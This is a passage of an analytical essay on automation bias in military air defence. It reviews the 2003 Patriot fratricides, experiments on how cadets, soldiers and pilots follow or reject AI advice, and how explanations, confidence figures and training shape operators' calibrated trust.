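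They could still disclose which recordings they used and how often the classifier was wrong in each test condition. A crew that knew the classifier performed badly on aircraft with damaged transponders would have good reason to doubt some of its answers, even if nobody could say how it reached them. Disclosure is a partial solution, since it covers only the conditions that somebody thought to test.

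### Does the operator need to understand the machine?

Bode and Watts think that operators cannot meaningfully control a weapon without a working understanding of it. If an operator's only job is to approve or veto what the machine proposes, an operator who does not know how it selects targets, or where it is weak, has no basis for a veto and will usually approve. Bode and Watts therefore want international law to require a "functional understanding" of how a weapon makes targeting decisions, including its known weaknesses, and to prohibit weapons that make this understanding impossible.

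Soldiers do not need to be able to read the code. In 2003, the most important thing for a Patriot crew to understand was which friendly aircraft the system was likely to confuse with missiles.

One objection is that people safely use plenty of machines they do not understand. Most soldiers could not explain how their radios work, but they know from experience that they do. Roff and Danks (2018), in *Trust but Verify*, accept that predictability and reliability are enough for trusting most equipment. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* similarly argues that unreliability should affect how, when and where militaries use weapons with AI, but that it does not justify a blanket conclusion about all of them. On this view, a crew could reasonably rely on a classifier that nobody understood if it had a good enough record at that job. McFarland, in *Reconciling Trust and Control*, observes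 that the idea of relying on trust in a system's behaviour is almost absent from discussions of regulating autonomous weapons.

Roff and Danks do not think a good record is enough reason to trust a truly autonomous weapon. Their slides, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, distinguish "thin" trust, which means knowing what something will do, from "thick" trust, which means knowing why. Thin trust works only in familiar contexts. Soldiers need thick trust in each other because battles change quickly and training cannot cover every situation. A weapon that adapts and makes its own plans will also do unfamiliar things, but soldiers are unlikely to know its reasons, and it may not have reasons in the human sense. Roff and Danks conclude that giving a weapon more autonomy may make soldiers trust it less. They suggest training the weapon with its unit, using specialist handlers like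 those who work with military animals, and designing the development process so that everyone understands the weapon and its uses.

A familiar machine can be in an unfamiliar context, as Patriot was among so many friendly jets in 2003. Thin trust may therefore not be enough for Patriot, even though it would seem to be enough for a system that is much simpler than the weapons they have in mind and does not make its own plans.

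Test records are weakest as evidence about this kind of change because tests contain few unusual cases. If 10 of 1,000 test cases are unusual and a system fails on all 10, it can still score 99 per cent. An operator's surprise is often a sign that the case is unusual. Suppose that in such cases the machine from the earlier example is right only 60 per cent of the time and the operator 80 per cent. When they disagree, the machine is right only about 27 per cent of the time, so an operator who deferred to it because of its overall record would usually be wrong.

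A crew can use a machine without knowing how it works inside, as the objection says, but a single overall score is not an adequate substitute for that knowledge. The crew needs a record of how the machine performs in each kind of situation and a way to recognise which situation it is in. Recognising the situation requires some of the understanding that Bode and Watts ask for. Someone has to know whether a descending jet with a broken transponder resembles the aircraft in the tests in the features the machine uses. That person could be a specialist at headquarters if the crew has time to call, but if there is only a minute, someone in the crew has to know.

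Even operators who understand the machine can make a bad decision. In January 2020, an Iranian crew using a Tor-M1, a vehicle-mounted short-range air-defence system, shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran and killed all 176 people on board. According to an Iranian commander, the crew had been warned of incoming cruise missiles and mistook the airliner for one. They could not reach their superiors for permission to fire, and had about ten seconds to interpret the data. They also seem to have had no overall picture of the air traffic. An expert quoted by Bode and Watts thought that the aircraft's speed, altitude and position in a civilian corridor should have been enough to identify it. If so, the crew needed time and composure to use that evidence more than they needed to know how a Tor-M1 works.

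### Showing the machine's reasons

A recent experiment shows how things can go wrong when a display gives reasons for its advice to make up for what operators could not learn beforehand. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people each assessed the prices of 16 used cars with help from an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. Half saw only the AI's overall advice, while the other half also saw its separate conclusions from the photographs and from the specifications. Some participants in each half also received written explanations.

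The AI was right about 75 per cent of the cars both when its two separate assessments agreed and when they disagreed, so agreement was no evidence that the advice was correct.

| What the researchers compared | Followed correct advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Separate assessments: hidden → shown | 69.8% → 74.7% | 41.9% → 35.8% |
| The same, when the assessments agreed | 70.8% → 80.0% | 37.5% → 25.0% |
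| The same, when the assessments disagreed | 68.8% → 69.4% | 46.2% → 46.7% |
| Written explanations: absent → present | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% |

Showing the separate assessments made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. The whole effect came from cases where the assessments agreed. When the assessments disagreed, people could see the conflict but did not act on it. Written explanations also made people follow correct advice more often, but did not help them catch errors. People rejected wrong advice slightly less often, though this difference could easily be due to chance.

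People who received both additions made the right decision 66.9 per cent of the time, compared with 61.8 per cent for people who received neither. They did better because they followed the AI more often and it was usually right. Following it every time would have raised their accuracy to 75 per cent. If the AI had been right in only a quarter of cases and people had behaved the same way, the additions would have reduced their accuracy from about 50 per cent to 46. An AI could well be that unreliable when it assesses an unusual track.

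Mishra and colleagues suggest that the additions described how the AI had reached its answer without providing any new evidence about the car. The two assessments also came from the same AI model, so they could share the same mistakes. Something similar could easily happen in air defence. A message that the Tornado's track matched the speed, descent and heading of an anti-radiation missile might have been accurate, but it would have made the crew more confident in a wrong answer.

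Explaining a machine's mistakes can also raise trust in it. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a review of research on explanations, describes an experiment in which an automated aid indicated whether there was a camouflaged soldier in each photograph of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army base. Explanations of the aid's errors increased participants' trust in it. The added trust could be reasonable if the explanations helped people recognise the next error, but it could also be misplaced, because explaining why the aid fails does not make it more accurate.

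An explanation would be more useful if it helped the operator to test the recommendation. For the Tornado, the display could have listed what did not fit the profile of a missile, or shown what a friendly jet coming in to land would look like on the same screen. The US Navy's research after the Vincennes disaster produced a display of this kind. It listed the evidence for and against the current assessment, and the assumptions an officer had to make to accept that assessment. To treat a track as a threat, for example, the officer might have to assume that it was carrying a weapon, and could then send a friendly aircraft to check.

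### Confidence figures and warnings about limits

A confidence figure might help an operator recognise when a surprising answer is likely to be a mistake. The skin-lesion study by Ventura and colleagues used two figures that an air-defence display could imitate. The cancer score showed how strongly the AI's answer pointed to cancer, and the reliability score showed how closely the image resembled the AI's training examples. In one case, the cancer score was 98 out of 100 but the reliability score was only 11. In air defence, a classifier might similarly label a track hostile with great confidence although the track was unlike anything in its training data. An operator who saw both figures would have a reason to suspect that the label was wrong.

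This idea is promising, but the study could not show whether it worked because every participant saw both scores. One of the introductions tested, a warning about the AI's limitations, had a modest effect. The group that received it differed reliably from the least informed group on only three of the six measures of calibration for individual cases. The introductions accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in calibration, while the set of pictures people saw accounted for about 31 per cent.

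The air-defence officers who spoke to Liebhaber and Feher had less confidence in a numerical threat rating because it implied more precision than such a subjective judgement could have. They preferred "high", "medium" and "low". These labels are easy to read, but they omit information that a crew may need. "High" could cover tracks with a 60 per cent chance of being hostile as well as tracks with a 95 per cent chance, and the firing threshold could lie between them.

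A precise confidence figure can also mislead if conditions differ from those in the training data. If developers train a classifier on recordings from a heavy attack, its confidence figures for hostile tracks may be much too high on a quiet day. Before a crew relies on a figure of 90 per cent, somebody should check that about nine in ten tracks given that figure are hostile in the conditions the crew will face.

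### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another remedy is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. In their reviews of earlier research, both Ventura and colleagues and Mishra and colleagues report that this reduces over-reliance. Mishra and colleagues add that it takes more effort.

The effort and time required are serious obstacles for an air-defence crew. The crew would also need a display that hid the computer's identification until they had made their own. Patriot's manual identification mode comes close, but the Army considered it slower.

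Prompts also risk replacing one mistake with another. Liebhaber and Feher describe Aegis operators who fitted new data into their first idea of what an aircraft was. An operator who has already entered "airliner" may likewise interpret a correct missile warning to fit that answer. Prompts are therefore better suited to slow aircraft than to ballistic missiles, because slow aircraft leave the crew time to look for more evidence after a disagreement.

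### From car prices to an engagement station

Most of these results come from members of the public doing unfamiliar tasks in which a mistake hurt nobody. Air-defence crews know their work better, and expertise does seem to help. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with people recruited online on decisions about tutoring. When participants saw only the AI's suggested label and it was wrong, the tutors made the wrong decision 66.0 per cent of the time and the online recruits 75.5 per cent. But when the AI gave its reasoning in writing without highlighting the relevant text, the groups did not differ significantly, so a plausible written argument may have been enough to remove the tutors' modest advantage.

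Time pressure probably makes most explanations less useful, because a crew with a minute to decide cannot read much. Puscas warns that dashboards meant to make AI easier to understand also add complexity, which can weaken human control. A simple sign that two parts of the system agree takes almost no time to notice, so the misplaced confidence that Mishra and colleagues found could easily persist in a real engagement. Designers should not apply the percentages from that experiment to soldiers, but they should take the direction of the effect seriously until someone tests it on crews.

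The closest evidence from real crews is much older. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Decision Support System*, tested an early version of the Navy's decision support display on eight expert teams in a simulator. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions with many ambiguous tracks and little time. Each team completed two with its usual equipment alone and two with the display added. With the display, the teams needed to talk less to clarify the situation, identified more of the critical contacts early and took more defensive actions against imminent threats.

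These results are encouraging because the participants were experts working under pressure. Unlike the explanations in the car experiment, the display mainly presented existing data more clearly, because its designers wanted to leave as much of the decision as possible to the officers. But the researchers could not separate the effects of the display's parts, so the benefit may have come from the plot of an aircraft's past movements and not from any list of reasons. The reported results also do not show whether the officers became better at rejecting a wrong assessment by the computer.

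## What experiments show about military users' reliance on machine advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, observed that most experiments on automation bias had been small, American and unrelated to military work. They ran a much larger one on identifying aircraft, and other researchers have since tested cadets, officers, pilots and Israeli soldiers. Some participants followed wrong advice, while others seem to have ignored advice altogether. These results are easier to reconcile when we consider what the participants could see for themselves and what the researchers measured.

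### An aircraft quiz in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. They practised on five pictures, with no time limit and immediate feedback.

Participants then completed ten test rounds, in which the aircraft was partly hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify it. In most rounds an adviser then offered an identification, and participants could keep their first answer or change it. The adviser was either an AI or a human analyst, and either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. Its advice was either right or wrong. These three variables produced eight conditions, and a ninth had no advice.

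Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI, based on a short quiz, experience with programming and AI products, and how much the person had heard about AI. People with the lowest scores changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent for people with middling scores and 16 per cent for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

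The curve is weaker evidence of over-reliance than it looks, because it counts every change of answer, including those from wrong to right. A separate analysis is more helpful because it shows how many changes were improvements. Among people who had done badly during practice, about half of the changes made on AI advice by those with little background in AI were improvements, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those with a lot. This suggests that people who knew more about AI were better at choosing when to follow its advice.

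Very few people were at the top of the scale, however, and only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both quiz questions fully correctly. Participants were also not assigned to learn about AI, so those with high scores may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Less skilled participants were also more likely to change their answers after AI advice. Those who got every practice picture wrong did so more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with perfect scores. The average participant got only 53 per cent right in practice, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Someone who is nearly guessing has good reason to listen to a well-tested adviser, so some of what looks like automation bias may have been sensible.

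### The same quiz at West Point

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) gave the same test in May 2025 to 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. They had invited all 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course and offered a tiny amount of course credit for taking part. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the nine-country survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

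The results suggested that cadets follow bad advice less often. The researchers had thought this might happen because West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and responsible decision-making. They had also considered that cadets might follow bad advice more often, because the military values speed and most officers lack technical training in AI.

The researchers measured automation bias by counting how often someone changed a correct answer to match wrong advice from the AI. They used only the five easier rounds, in which the picture showed enough to check the AI's answer.

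| | Matched civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Times a person switched to the AI's wrong answer | 143 | 20 |
| As a share of all those rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| As a share of rounds with wrong advice | about 18% | about 8% |
| Estimate adjusted for other differences | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The figures of 9.0 and 3.9 per cent make following wrong advice look about half as common as it was, because they are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, and the AI was right in about half of these. The shares of rounds with wrong advice, 18 and 8 per cent, are more informative. The adjusted estimates are similar because the researchers based them only on those rounds.

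Even these figures include people whose first answer was already wrong, so they had no correct answer to give up. If first answers were as accurate in the test as in the practice, civilians gave up a correct answer in about 35 per cent of the cases where the AI wrongly contradicted them, and cadets in about 10 per cent. These estimates are rough because the test was harder than the practice, but they suggest that the real gap between the groups was larger than the published one.

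The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when it was still being tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference (6.5 and 6.1 per cent). Neither distinction had a significant effect on the civilians. Kahn and colleagues report much higher overall switching rates elsewhere in the paper without explaining the discrepancy, so the differences between groups are more reliable than the exact percentages.

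The cadets were responding to a claim about reliability that they could not check. In this experiment, the description of the adviser's test record gave no real information, because both kinds of adviser were right about half the time. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of calibrated trust, and it is sensible to consider an adviser's test record. Relying on such a claim would serve the cadets well in the field if it were accurate, but a Patriot crew in 2003 could have heard equally reassuring claims about its system.

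The cadets were more excited about AI than the civilians were, and also more worried about its dangers. Civilians who thought AI was more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, but among the cadets, those who disagreed were ahead by 7 points.

### Whether training explains the difference

Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training probably helped, but they acknowledge that they cannot prove it, mainly because people were not randomly assigned to attend West Point. The academy selects its students, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey. Those who did may have been unusually conscientious. They also had a professional reason to take an aircraft-identification test seriously, unlike members of the public answering an online survey.

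The groups also differed demographically. Men made up 72 per cent of the cadets and 43 per cent of the civilians, and women in the larger survey changed their answers slightly more often than men. The civilians came from nine countries.

The civilians took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task does not depend on technological knowledge, and that the average person probably still knows little about AI. The first point is convincing for identifying aircraft, but chatbots came into everyday use between the two surveys, and many of the cadets had probably seen an AI make a confident mistake. Kahn and colleagues attribute some of the cadets' higher AI scores to their greater exposure to AI.

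Skill is perhaps the strongest rival explanation. The cadets were much better at the task, and people who can identify an aircraft themselves need advice less. The researchers tried to control for this with a statistical model that included practice scores, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex. The difference between cadets and civilians remained, and none of the other factors had a significant effect.

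This suggests that skill is not the whole explanation, but five practice pictures measure skill only crudely, so adjusting for them removes only part of its influence. The same model also weakens the case that education about AI protected the cadets. If it had, people with more background in AI should have followed wrong advice less often, and the model did not detect this. Something else about the cadets, such as their general military training or how hard they tried, may have mattered more.

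West Point could settle much of this by randomly choosing half of a class to take its AI instruction a term early, then testing everyone before the other half began. The two groups would be alike in selection, motivation and year of testing, so a difference in their results would be good evidence that the instruction worked.

### Did people reject correct advice?

Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in 44.4 per cent of the cadets' rounds and 45.1 per cent of the civilians'. They conclude that both groups were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept wrong advice, and that whatever protected the cadets against automation bias had not made them more willing to follow the machine when it was right.

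These figures almost certainly include people who already agreed with the AI. They too are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, and the AI was right in only about half of those. As shares of the rounds with correct advice, they come to about 90 per cent in both groups. For 90 per cent of people to have rejected correct advice, at least 90 per cent would have had to start with the wrong answer. But the cadets got 77 per cent right in practice, and even guessing would give the right answer about half the time.

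This is because the researchers counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer to match it. A cadet who correctly identified an enemy aircraft, received the same answer from the AI and kept it would therefore count as averse to algorithms. The researchers warn that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from other reasons for not switching, such as confidence in a first answer.

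The real rate at which the cadets rejected correct advice that contradicted them depends on how many of their first answers were right. They received correct AI advice in roughly 258 of the easier rounds and changed their answer in about 29 of them. If 60 per cent of their first answers were right, they rejected about 72 per cent of the correct advice that contradicted them. The figure falls to about half if 77 per cent were right, as during practice, and to zero if 89 per cent were right. The published totals are therefore consistent with both severe algorithm aversion and none at all, and cannot show which error was more common.

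### Israeli soldiers and human sources

A much larger experiment with military participants also reports algorithm aversion. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, tested a replica of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property).

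*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study that Shereshevsky ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system, but the gap disappeared when they received more detailed information. According to a reader's comment on Schneier on Security, the second experiment added three points of source data to the scenarios.

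Shereshevsky uses the result to challenge legal scholars who assume that soldiers will approve whatever a targeting system recommends. He is right that they have often assumed this without testing it. He also says that his is a single study "with clear limitations".

Comparing a machine with a human source does not show whether participants approved too many strikes. If soldiers approved 90 per cent of unjustified strikes when the information came from an officer and 80 per cent when it came from an AI, they would trust the AI less but still approve most of the unjustified strikes. Reluctance to approve an AI's strike also counts as algorithm aversion only if the AI was at least as reliable as the alternative. If it was less reliable, or if nobody knew how reliable it was, the participants may have been appropriately careful.

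For the same reason, it isn't clear that closing the gap was an improvement. According to the abstract, explanations led to more thoughtful evaluations. But in the used-car experiment, explanations made people follow the AI more often without helping them catch its mistakes. To find out whether the Israeli participants became better judges, researchers would need to know which strikes the participants should have refused.

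### Australian cadets and labels they did not use

In 2024, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy on decisions that each had a correct answer (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). Each cadet played a gunner protecting a reconnaissance team from a distance and watched 12 short videos in which a stranger approached the team or walked past it. The cadets could shoot by clicking a mouse, but their orders allowed this only if they had positively identified hostile intent.

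Some videos carried correct or incorrect labels like those from AI object-recognition software. Neither kind of label made a statistically significant difference to how often the cadets made the correct decision.

The cadets' accuracy depended heavily on what the stranger was carrying. In the sharper version of one set of videos, the published estimates imply that they decided correctly about 93 per cent of the time when he had a rifle, but only about 29 per cent when he had a camera, which means they shot most of the people holding cameras. Correct labels should have helped most in these cases, yet the researchers found no sign that labels helped overall.

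Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets preferred to trust their own eyes. They had also warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore the labels completely. With only 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of the labels in either direction.

This result may not apply to air defence. The Australian cadets could see the stranger, and the West Point cadets could see at least part of the aircraft, so they could ignore the label and judge for themselves. A Patriot operator sees a symbol that the computer has produced, and has much less to compare the label with. Experiments that show participants the target may therefore underestimate how much an air-defence crew depends on the machine.

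### What officers say and what aviators do

Other researchers have asked senior officers about trust instead of testing their decisions. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The officers rated their trust in nine versions of a new AI technology that the Army adopted in an imagined large war. The versions varied randomly in nine features, including the technology's precision, its autonomy and the number of civilians it killed. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate how much each feature affects the ratings.

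Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Average trust was 0.70 for the most precise technology and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when humans and the machine shared control, but 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. The officers also trusted manually operated technology less than shared control, so more human control did not always increase their trust. International regulation increased trust, while the use of the same technology by China or Russia had little effect.

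Civilian deaths had the largest effect on trust. Moving from the fewest deaths to the most lowered it by 0.31, almost three times as much as moving to the highest precision raised it. This suggests the officers were rating more than reliability. A weapon can do exactly what its operators expect and still kill many civilians, and an officer may reasonably refuse to use it. A single question about trust combines the stakes with the quality of the machine's evidence, while the firing formula treats them separately.

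Lushenko argues that his results contradict claims that service members defer uncritically to machines. The results do show that senior officers have reservations, and one wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." But an officer who expresses doubts in a survey may behave differently at a console. Lushenko had already warned, in the full title of Lushenko (2023), *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, that officers may approve technologies they do not trust.

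A small US Army experiment directly compared trust with behaviour. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) tested 17 active-duty military aviators on a computer simulation in which they had to handle four flying-related tasks at once. They could turn on automation for any task, either on their own initiative or after a prompt. The automation was 70 per cent reliable in some trials and 90 per cent in others.

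Aviators who said they generally trusted technology also reported more trust in this automation, but neither kind of reported trust predicted how much they used it. The type of task and the workload mattered more. Aviators followed more of the automation's prompts when their workload was heavier. Using the automation improved their scores but did not make the work feel easier.

With only 17 participants, Ranes and colleagues could easily have missed a real link between trust and use. The finding about workload is more worrying for air defence. If busy people accept more prompts, a crew may be least likely to question the machine during a heavy attack. That could be appropriate if most tracks are hostile, but the crew would be accepting prompts because it was busy, whether or not the prompts were correct.

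### Thirteen pilots and one unreliable drone

Earlier laboratory research found that one unreliable device can reduce people's trust in the reliable devices around it, which psychologists call the pull-down effect. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes an experiment in which Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and his colleagues tested whether this happened with real pilots.

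Thirteen experienced fighter pilots, some retired, monitored four drones at a time in a realistic cockpit simulator. They had to report unusual behaviour and choose one drone to attack a ground target. In four of the six scenarios, one drone made errors. The pilots found this drone more demanding to deal with, but its errors did not significantly reduce their trust in the other three.

The result suggests that experienced pilots can judge each machine by its own behaviour. Lyons cautions that the sample was small and that other researchers need to repeat the study. The researchers also gave the drones different names and suggested they had different capabilities, expecting this to help the pilots tell them apart, but it had no apparent effect.

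Judging each drone separately is not always right. Mistakes caused by one drone's damaged sensor reveal little about the others, but if a drone misidentifies a target because of a fault in software that all four share, the pilot should trust all of them less. Pilots would have to know the cause of an error to tell these cases apart. Similarly, if the batteries in a Patriot battalion run the same software, a false track at one should worry the crews of the others.

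### The trouble with a machine that is nearly always right

A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. This agrees with the earlier finding that failures hurt performance more when automation is more reliable. A likely reason is that people stop checking when they rarely see mistakes.

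Kahn and colleagues take the review to mean that greater accuracy makes automation bias more likely. But the comparison they quote does not isolate accuracy, because the two aids also differed in consistency. Constant mediocre performance may not remind users to pay attention the way occasional poor performance does.

A more accurate machine can be safer even if people catch a smaller share of its mistakes. For example, if a machine is wrong in 10 of 100 cases and its operator catches 7 of those errors, 3 get through. If a second machine is wrong in only 1 of 100 cases, fewer than 1 error per 100 cases gets through on average, even if its operator catches only a fifth of them. In this example, making the second machine as inaccurate as the first to keep its operator alert would let more errors through. But if conditions changed and the second machine suddenly became as unreliable as the first,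 while its operator still caught only a fifth of the errors, 8 in 100 cases would get through.

This also limits how far the West Point experiment applies to military service. The AI there was wrong about half the time, and a cadet who knew the aircraft could see many of its mistakes within a few minutes. A crew might work with a real system for months without noticing an error. The experiment may therefore underestimate how often trained officers would follow wrong advice when it is rare. It also tested only whether people followed a wrong recommendation, not whether they would miss a threat when the machine gave no alert.

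### Fatigue, fear, rank and real consequences

According to Defense One (2026), one hypothesis in the West Point study was that the pressures of battle would make military users more inclined to trust faulty advice. The only pressure in the test was a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds for each picture, and the whole survey took the typical cadet 12 minutes. Lushenko acknowledges that his own survey did not reproduce the lost sleep and anxiety of a crisis. Neither experiment can show how someone would respond to an alert near the end of a night shift, after weeks of false alarms.

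Fear could increase or reduce reliance. The crew that shot down the Tornado believed a missile was coming straight at them, so they had a strong reason to accept the machine's answer quickly. An operator who mainly fears killing a friendly pilot might hesitate to accept a correct answer. None of these experiments put participants in either position. Anger may also matter. According to the same reader's comment on Schneier on Security, Israeli participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes, and such feelings could be much stronger after an attack on a soldier's own unit.

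Participants in most of these experiments also decided alone, whereas a Patriot crew works within a chain of command. A junior operator who doubts a track may have to contradict a superior who believes it. Lushenko notes that leaders set the norms for adopting AI, so subordinates may appear to trust a machine because they think they should. Kahn and colleagues add that standing procedures could require people to trust an AI more than its accuracy warrants, and they suggest studying this with teams. A cadet who resists bad advice in a private survey might not resist it after being ordered to follow the system.

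Dobos and colleagues discuss "moral buffering", in which people defer to a machine partly to avoid feeling responsible for the result. People have little such motive in a simulation, where nobody dies and no board of inquiry follows. Participants may also be more careful because they know researchers are watching them. Both effects would make automation bias look rarer than it is in service. But some participants may answer carelessly because nothing is at stake, which would make it look more common.

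Armies could get closer to real conditions by adding false tracks to ordinary exercises without warning the crews, late in a long shift and with their usual officers present. The crews would be tired, and anyone who doubted a track would have to challenge superiors, although everyone would still know that no real missile was coming.

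## How crews can be trained to doubt at the right moments

False tracks in an exercise can show how well a crew catches the machine's mistakes. They can also train the crew to catch more of them, but only if the crew learns when to doubt the machine rather than to be suspicious of it in general.

### Doubt as a skill

A skilled sceptic knows the conditions in which the machine fails, the cue that signals them, the check to run, and when to stop checking and act. For Patriot, one such condition is a friendly jet descending towards the radar. The cue is a missile symbol close to a route friendly aircraft use to fly home, and the check is a call to someone who knows which aircraft are still out. The time limit depends on how soon the supposed missile would arrive. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, use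 the term "situation-specific trust" for the attitude of an operator who relies on the automation where it works well and looks out for particular situations in which its recommendations are suspect.

A general warning to be careful contains none of this information. In an invented example, a crew receives 100 missile alerts, 90 caused by real missiles and 10 by friendly aircraft. The cue accompanies 8 of the false alerts and 9 of the real ones. A quick check exposes 7 of those 8 false alerts but wrongly clears 1 of the 9 missiles.

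| What the crew does | Friendly aircraft shot at | Missiles let through |
|---|---|---|
| Follows every alert | 10 | 0 |
| Rejects one alert in five, whatever it looks like | 8 | 18 |
| Checks only the alerts with the cue | 3 | 1 |

The vaguely cautious crew spares 2 friendly aircraft but lets 18 missiles through. The crew that responds to the cue has to check only 17 alerts, spares 7 friendly aircraft and lets 1 missile through. Responding to the cue is better than following every alert unless letting a missile through is more than seven times as bad as shooting at a friendly aircraft.

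The crew also has to know when a check would take too long. It has time for a 20-second call to headquarters if 50 seconds remain before launch, but with only 15 seconds left it has to decide based on what it already knows.

### Hawley's requirements

In 2017, Hawley set out three requirements for using automated weapons prudently. Users must accept that the system is fallible and build trust gradually, learning from experience when to rely on it and when to look more closely. They must also develop real expertise by practising on "tough cases". Finally, developers must stop fixing detailed requirements at the start and leaving most of the serious testing until the design is almost finished. Late testing also affects training, because crews can rehearse only the failures that somebody has found, and failures found late leave little time to prepare.

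Hawley and colleagues cite an estimate that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time work, to become an entry-level expert in any complex activity. They compare this with the preparation that Patriot crews and American air traffic controllers received.

| Job | Time to qualify, as of 2006 |
|---|---|
| US Patriot tactical control officer | About 8 months |
| US Patriot tactical control assistant | About 9 months |
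| Israeli Patriot tactical control officer | At least 31 months |
| US air traffic controller (en route) | 28 to 40 months |

These totals include time spent learning on the job. More than half of the American enlisted course covered maintenance, while the Israeli courses dealt only with fighting the air battle. The comparison makes eight months look short for a job in which a mistake can kill a friendly crew. It does not show that longer preparation led to better decisions, and Hawley and colleagues do not claim that the Israelis or the air traffic controllers had found the right length of training.

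### What the Army changed after 2003

In Hawley's view, the Army's most important change after the two shootdowns was to accept that Patriot is not always right. The Army also taught trainees to question the system, had them practise with incidents like the shootdowns, and increased oversight of firing decisions.

But soldiers still moved on before they became really proficient at the console. The enlisted course grew only from 19 weeks in 2006 to almost 20 weeks in 2019, according to the Fort Sill Tribune. Hawley adds that most changes were additions to old courses, and that the Army had not adopted the new training methods specialists recommended.

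A 2006 test of new Patriot software showed how hard the problem was. The software addressed many of the faults that had appeared in Iraq. The test unit also tried out a fire coordination centre, a team at battalion headquarters similar in concept to the combat centre on an Aegis cruiser, which might give decision-makers a better picture than a two-person cabin crew had. *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) reports that the unit completed its training events before the test, but that individuals and crews did not reach their performance goals. Simulated fratricides and the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped or wrongly matched tracks, were still "all-too-frequent" during the test, according to Hawley.

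This result is discouraging, but it is weak evidence that retraining cannot work. Hawley says the unit was trained to inadequate standards, with unsuitable methods and too little feedback. He also does not say how many incidents there were, and the new software, organisation and training were all introduced together, so nobody could separate their effects.

### Rehearsing the machine's failures

Hawley and colleagues want trainers to tell crews how reliable the system is, why it fails and which conditions make failure more likely, and then to put them in situations where it fails. They cite research by Wickens, Dixon and Ambinder, who found that people can manage imperfect automation if someone warns them beforehand about the nature and source of its errors. But Hawley and colleagues do not report a trial comparing crews who had rehearsed failures with crews who had not. They also doubt that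 even well-prepared operators could always make the necessary judgements.

The West Point cadets' resistance to bad advice cannot replace evidence from a randomised trial, because the cadets were not randomly assigned to their training.

Failure practice could also make crews trust the machine too little. Hawley and colleagues cite a study by Lee and Moray to support the view that operators will not use automation they distrust if they have a choice. Patriot crews must use the system, but they can still hesitate or veto a correct engagement.

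The risk is greatest if trainers make failures much more common than they are in service. In the example of 100 alerts, 53 per cent of alerts with the cue are real missiles. Suppose half of all alerts in training are false, and the crew comes to expect the same in battle. When the cue appears, the crew will put the chance of a real missile at only 11 per cent. If both mistakes are equally bad, it will hold fire when it should have fired. Trainers can reduce this risk by telling crews the best available estimate of the real error rate and by running many sessions in which the machine makes no mistakes.

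Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, created a task that could help test this. They asked 28 people, 11 of them with military service, to direct simulated drones looking for tornado survivors. The software suggested flight paths, switching every three minutes between good ones and poor ones that might send a drone through smoke or outside the search area. Nobody told the participants about the switches, but they could inspect a path before accepting or rejecting it.

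Participants acted more trustingly when they reported more trust, so asking them about it during the task helped predict what they would do. They did worse at the rescue task with eight drones and a larger search area than with four drones and a smaller area.

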